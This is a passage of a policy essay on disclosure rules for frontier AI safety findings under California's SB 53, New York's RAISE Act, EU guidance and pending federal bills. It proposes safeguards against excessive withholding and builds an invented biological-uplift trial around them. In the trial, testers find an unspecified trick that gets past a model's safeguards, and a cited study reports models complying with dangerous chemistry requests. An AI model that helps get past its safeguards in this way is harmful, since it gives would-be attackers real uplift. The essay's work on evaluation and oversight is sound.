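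The company may redact a document only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and it must keep the full text for five years. It does not have to give the full text to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction would first have to obtain that text, perhaps through a lawsuit. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

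The rules are much weaker for a model that the company uses only internally. Every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of that use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with "a specific need to know" may read them. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the company and a federal agency, so a federal nondisclosure agreement might override the duty to publish.

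SB 53 protects employees who report a danger if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate, but not leaks to journalists. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

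### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, copies most of California's rules, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must explain their redactions and keep full records for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million.

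Lawmakers in both states removed stronger checks from their legislation. New York's original act required an annual independent audit, with a redacted version for the public, and had its own whistleblower section, but the final act has neither. California's legislature dropped independent audits to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's new regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements," so it may be able to restore some of these checks by rule.

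The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also gives regulators more information than the public. Companies that sign it report to the EU's AI Office on their riskiest models. They publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

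Congress could still override the state laws (known as preemption). A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have blocked many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office singled out the California and New York safety laws, ArcaMax reported. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on a group that has fought every federal preemption effort since December 2025.

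The House bill on CAISI, the federal testing center, would not require it to publish its evaluations. A clause headed "Optional publication" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) leaves that decision to the center's director. Anything a company gives the center would be exempt from FOIA requests, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. The bill leaves unclear whether a test result counts as information the company provided. If so, companies could block publication of unfavorable results. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required the center to publish its guidelines, but the amended text dropped that requirement. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center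 measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later bill by Obernolte and Trahan, goes further than either state. A developer that redacted a safety report would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department, and large developers would need an annual independent audit. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement posted by Capitol Releases. The bill went to committee in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Both House bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

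### A trial with 120 volunteers

An invented case can show what further safeguards would add. Three weeks before a launch, a company asks 120 volunteers without relevant training to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Experts score the plans out of 100, with these averages:

| Group (40 volunteers each) | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 24 | 1.0 |
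| Internet and the model, safeguards on | 27 | 1.1 |
| Internet and the model, safeguards off | 52 | 2.2 |

The company decided beforehand to treat a model as dangerous if it at least doubled the internet-only score. This model reaches that threshold only with its safeguards off. The testers also find a trick that sometimes gets past the safeguards, and engineers start fixing the weakness. Marketing suggests announcing that the model "passed its safety tests."

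### A written reason for each withholding

For every item it holds back, the company would have to write down what harm release could cause and how. That is easy for the volunteers' plans, because someone could follow them, but hard for the three average scores, which suggests the company should publish the scores. Goitein and Shapiro proposed a short electronic form of this kind for government officials in their Brennan Center study. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's classification guide already explains why its entries need protection.

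If a requirement to explain redactions fails, the most likely reason is that companies repeat a stock phrase. In California, for example, a company could cite "public safety," a permitted ground, beside every redaction. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set standards for these explanations, which could prevent this. California's attorney general can already sue a large developer whose report doesn't comply. Anyone who requests records from a federal agency can sue and usually obtain a list of its reasons for withholding them, though Protect Democracy waited almost three months for its list.

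### Forbidden grounds

A company or agency should not withhold a finding because it is embarrassing, might provoke lawsuits or could delay a launch. SB 53 indirectly bars these reasons by leaving them off its list of permitted grounds for withholding. The government's ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment is hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely prove motive.

A better rule would have inspectors look at the company's conduct and ask whether it would have published the same kind of fact if it had been reassuring. If the company had run the same trial on its previous model, which raised the score only from 24 to 25, and published both numbers, it could hardly argue now that average scores endanger the public. The same test would work for CAISI, which published its evaluations of DeepSeek's models. If the center withheld a similar score for an American model, officials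 would have to point to a relevant difference, such as the American model still being unreleased.

A company could evade this rule by never publishing scores, which would be consistent but uninformative. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might help, because a claim that a model "passed its safety tests" leaves out the result with the safeguards off. An inspector general is best placed to enforce the rule at a federal agency, because they can read the internal messages that sometimes reveal a motive.

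### Withholding only the hazardous part

The company would publish its conclusion and as much of the evidence as it safely could, withholding only the details that would help someone do harm. For the conclusion, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold they set in advance. It also recommends that they report results from both before and after adding safeguards, and consider publishing the raw scores.

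A small experiment shows why both results matter. Bowen and colleagues gave four models weapons-related chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two look equally risky. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the questions were only a substitute for testing those versions.

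In the invented case, the company would publish all three scores, the size of the groups and the threshold. It would withhold the plans, the tasks and the trick. Federal agencies already have a similar duty, but they can claim that nothing is separable, as the White House did with its AI framework. Only someone who can read the full text can test that claim. A judge can do so for an agency, and the Commerce Department could do so for a company if the FRONTIER Act passed.

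### A public register

People can't challenge the withholding of a finding if they don't know the finding exists. A register would list each withheld finding with a number, a date, a broad subject, the type of reason for withholding it and a review date, but not the finding itself. The index of withheld records in the Protect Democracy lawsuit worked this way.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would create a voluntary federal program for reporting and tracking AI flaws. According to Quiver Quantitative, the program would include a national database and norms for deciding when to make a flaw public. But a voluntary database will mostly attract flaws that companies don't mind reporting, so a register of withheld findings would have to be compulsory.

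Even a compulsory register can miss findings that a company never records, and it could contain altered ones. To guard against alteration, the company could add a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code computed from its text. Nobody could reconstruct the document from the code, but changing a single word would produce a different code, so an inspector could later confirm that the company had not rewritten the finding.

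New York's regulator might be able to use its rulemaking power to create such a register for companies. Congress would probably have to require one for federal agencies, because officials sometimes treat even the existence of a classified finding as secret.

### An expiry date

Withholding could end automatically after a fixed period unless someone justified an extension. The precedent is automatic declassification, but its 25-year period would be far too long for AI, so six months would be a better default.

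In the invented case, the company could safely describe the trick after six months because its engineers had fixed it. The volunteers' plans would still be dangerous, so the company would need an extension to keep withholding them, and someone outside the company should approve it. Otherwise the holder could renew every secret as a matter of routine.

Secrecy can also expire when a specified event occurs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay its public report until the first ordinary release, provided it sent the report to the Commerce Department immediately. But a model might stay confidential for years, so this kind of expiry works best with a final date as well.

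Under California's retention rule, a company may delete redacted text after five years. Nobody could then check whether the redaction was justified, so any expiry date has to fall well before then. The attorney general could enforce the date against a company. An agency would need an outside body to rule on its extensions, as the panel of senior officials does for old classified records.

### Appeal to an outside body

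If a researcher thought a company had redacted too much, someone outside the company would read the full text and decide. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this idea. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures at least every six months. If federal or participating state officials thought a company had redacted the public version too heavily, they could ask a Commerce Department under secretary to review it within 30 days.

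The bill gives researchers, journalists and customers no right to request this review. The review covers only the outside organization's assessments, so it would not reach the company's own report on the 120 volunteers. The under secretary would be a government official outside the company, which is fair for a dispute between a researcher and a developer but not if the Commerce Department's own testing center is withholding the finding.

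Disputes over government findings could go to a panel like the one for classified records. The agency holding the finding would not vote. The existing panel has a backlog, so a new one would need a deadline with a consequence. For example, if the panel had not ruled within 60 days, the agency would have to publish everything except the details it had listed as hazardous. Requesters could still go to court afterward.

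### Full access for legislators and inspectors

Some people outside the company or agency should be able to see everything. Senators read thousands of classified files on missing servicemen in the early 1990s, so complete access is possible even for sensitive records. For AI, inspectors would need more than documents, because they might want to repeat the volunteer trial themselves with the safeguards off.

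Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use sets to describe the conflict this creates. P is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R is the information the evaluator needs. If any item belongs to both, there is a privacy problem. If the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide, the problem is mutual. Here the model without safeguards belongs to both P and R. The inspectors also want to hide their test questions, which the developer might want to see to check the result or might later use in training.

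Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could also let inspectors test one version of a model and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let inspectors confirm that the tested and sold versions were the same without revealing anything about how the company built them.

Access to withheld findings often fails as a safeguard because the people who have it cannot act on it. A legislator who reads a secret finding may be unable to mention it in a debate. California's officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but they don't have to. The House CAISI bill requires annual reports to two congressional committees on the center's budget, staffing and priorities, but the reports need not list evaluations the center chose not to publish. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence and enforce it through the center's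 funding. Companies are harder to oversee, and a state regulator would need explicit legal authority to inspect their files.

### Random audits with penalties

Goitein and Shapiro wanted inspectors general to check a sample of each official's classification decisions, and agencies to punish serious or repeated overclassification. They also proposed letting employees challenge markings anonymously and rewarding those who were right. These measures were meant to make officials fear the consequences of unnecessary secrecy as well as those of leaks.

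Suppose the company withholds 200 items in a year, 20 of them without good reason. An auditor who checks 20 items at random has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the unjustified ones. But a company decides about one finding at a time, and each item has only a 10 percent chance of being checked. In the earlier example, a company found that its model gave advice on a nerve agent, and publishing the finding had an expected cost of $40 million. The table compares that cost with the expected penalty for hiding the finding for 180 days, assuming that courts impose the maximum and, under the FRONTIER Act, count each day as a new violation.

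| Rule | Maximum penalty | Chance of a check | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 10% | $0.1 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $180 million | 10% | $18 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $180 million | 25% | $45 million |

Only the last line would change the company's decision. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, so smaller penalties might be enough in practice. It also assumes that auditors look for needless redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, the auditor would get the full text of redacted documents but would report on whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

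Government penalties for overclassification have apparently gone unused, so agencies would have to make some consequences automatic. For example, a second reader could review all decisions by an official who has made repeated mistakes.

### What the public would learn, and when

Under all eight safeguards, most of the hypothetical company's finding would be public when the model went on sale. A rival might publish a similar result about its own model nine months later.

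| Part of the finding | Day one | After six months | After the rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the threshold with safeguards off but not with them on | Public | Public | Public |
| The three scores, the group sizes and the date of the trial | Public | Public | Public |
| The number of other danger tests, and the reason for each redaction | Public | Public | Public |
| The trick that got past the safeguards | Listed in the register | Public, after the repair | Public |
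| Which broad stages of planning the model helped with most | Listed in the register | Withheld, with an approved extension | Public, if a reviewer agrees |
| The volunteers' plans and the exact tasks | Listed in the register | Withheld, with an approved extension | Withheld |

The rival's result should trigger a review, not an automatic release. It weakens the argument that publication would draw attention to the danger, so the company could probably reveal which stages the model helped with, but the plans would be no safer to release. The reviewer should also read both companies' results together, because two harmless descriptions might reveal a method when combined, as Representative Combest warned about declassified records.

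If two rival developers found the same danger and each kept it secret, neither would know that the other had found it. An inspector with access to both sets of findings could tell officials that the danger affected more than one model. This is one of the strongest arguments for giving a single body access to every developer's findings.

The outcome would be quite different under today's rules if a federal laboratory had run the trial. Officials could classify the results, but they would have to mark each paragraph separately, which should still leave the conclusion free for release. Even then, the public would hear it only if someone announced it or knew to request it. SB 53 would not help, because its duties fall on developers.

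### Leaks through the register

A register entry can reveal which model a withheld finding concerns. If only one company launched a model in March, an entry dated March that mentions biology identifies that model, and criminals might concentrate on breaking its safeguards. Publishing entries every three months, without company names, would make the model harder to identify. With eight developers on the list, outsiders could guess which one had made the finding but would not know.

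An entry for a released model adds little danger, because California already requires a summary of the results. The danger is greatest for a downloaded model that nobody can recall or repair, because attackers would learn from the entry that the model was worth trying, while defenders could do little with the same information. Inspectors should be able to delay such an entry, but only with an outside signature and an end date.

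### Captured reviewers

Reviewers may come to share the interests of the people they review. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report annually on how independent the outside organizations are from the AI industry. A regulator could reduce the problem further by assigning reviewers at random and charging developers a common fee. New York already plans to charge large developers for its oversight office.

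Government reviewers have a different weakness, since they may answer to the officials who want a finding hidden. CAISI's reported informal line to the White House creates that risk. Giving access to several bodies, such as a federal agency, a state regulator and a congressional committee, makes it harder to capture all of them, but it also means more people could leak the findings.

### Fewer tests

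The most serious drawback of a reporting requirement is that companies might stop looking for dangers. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If finding the danger early would save the company $50 million, the test is worth 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, and the company runs it. If publishing the result would also cost the company $40 million, the test is worth only 0.1 × ($50 million − $40 million) = $1 million, and the company skips it.

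A duty to test would solve this. If skipping the test brought a $5 million fine, the company would lose less by running it, at a net cost of $1 million. Someone would then have to decide which tests to require and keep the list current, and a poor list could crowd out better tests that companies design themselves.

The House CAISI bill would forbid governments to regulate a company based on what it shared with the center. Companies would have less reason to fear testing, but officials who learned from this sharing that a model could help with a biological weapon could not use that information to restrict it.

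California's law already makes some neglect visible. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company that had promised the volunteer trial could not drop it without public notice. But it could avoid promising a trial, because the law lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds.
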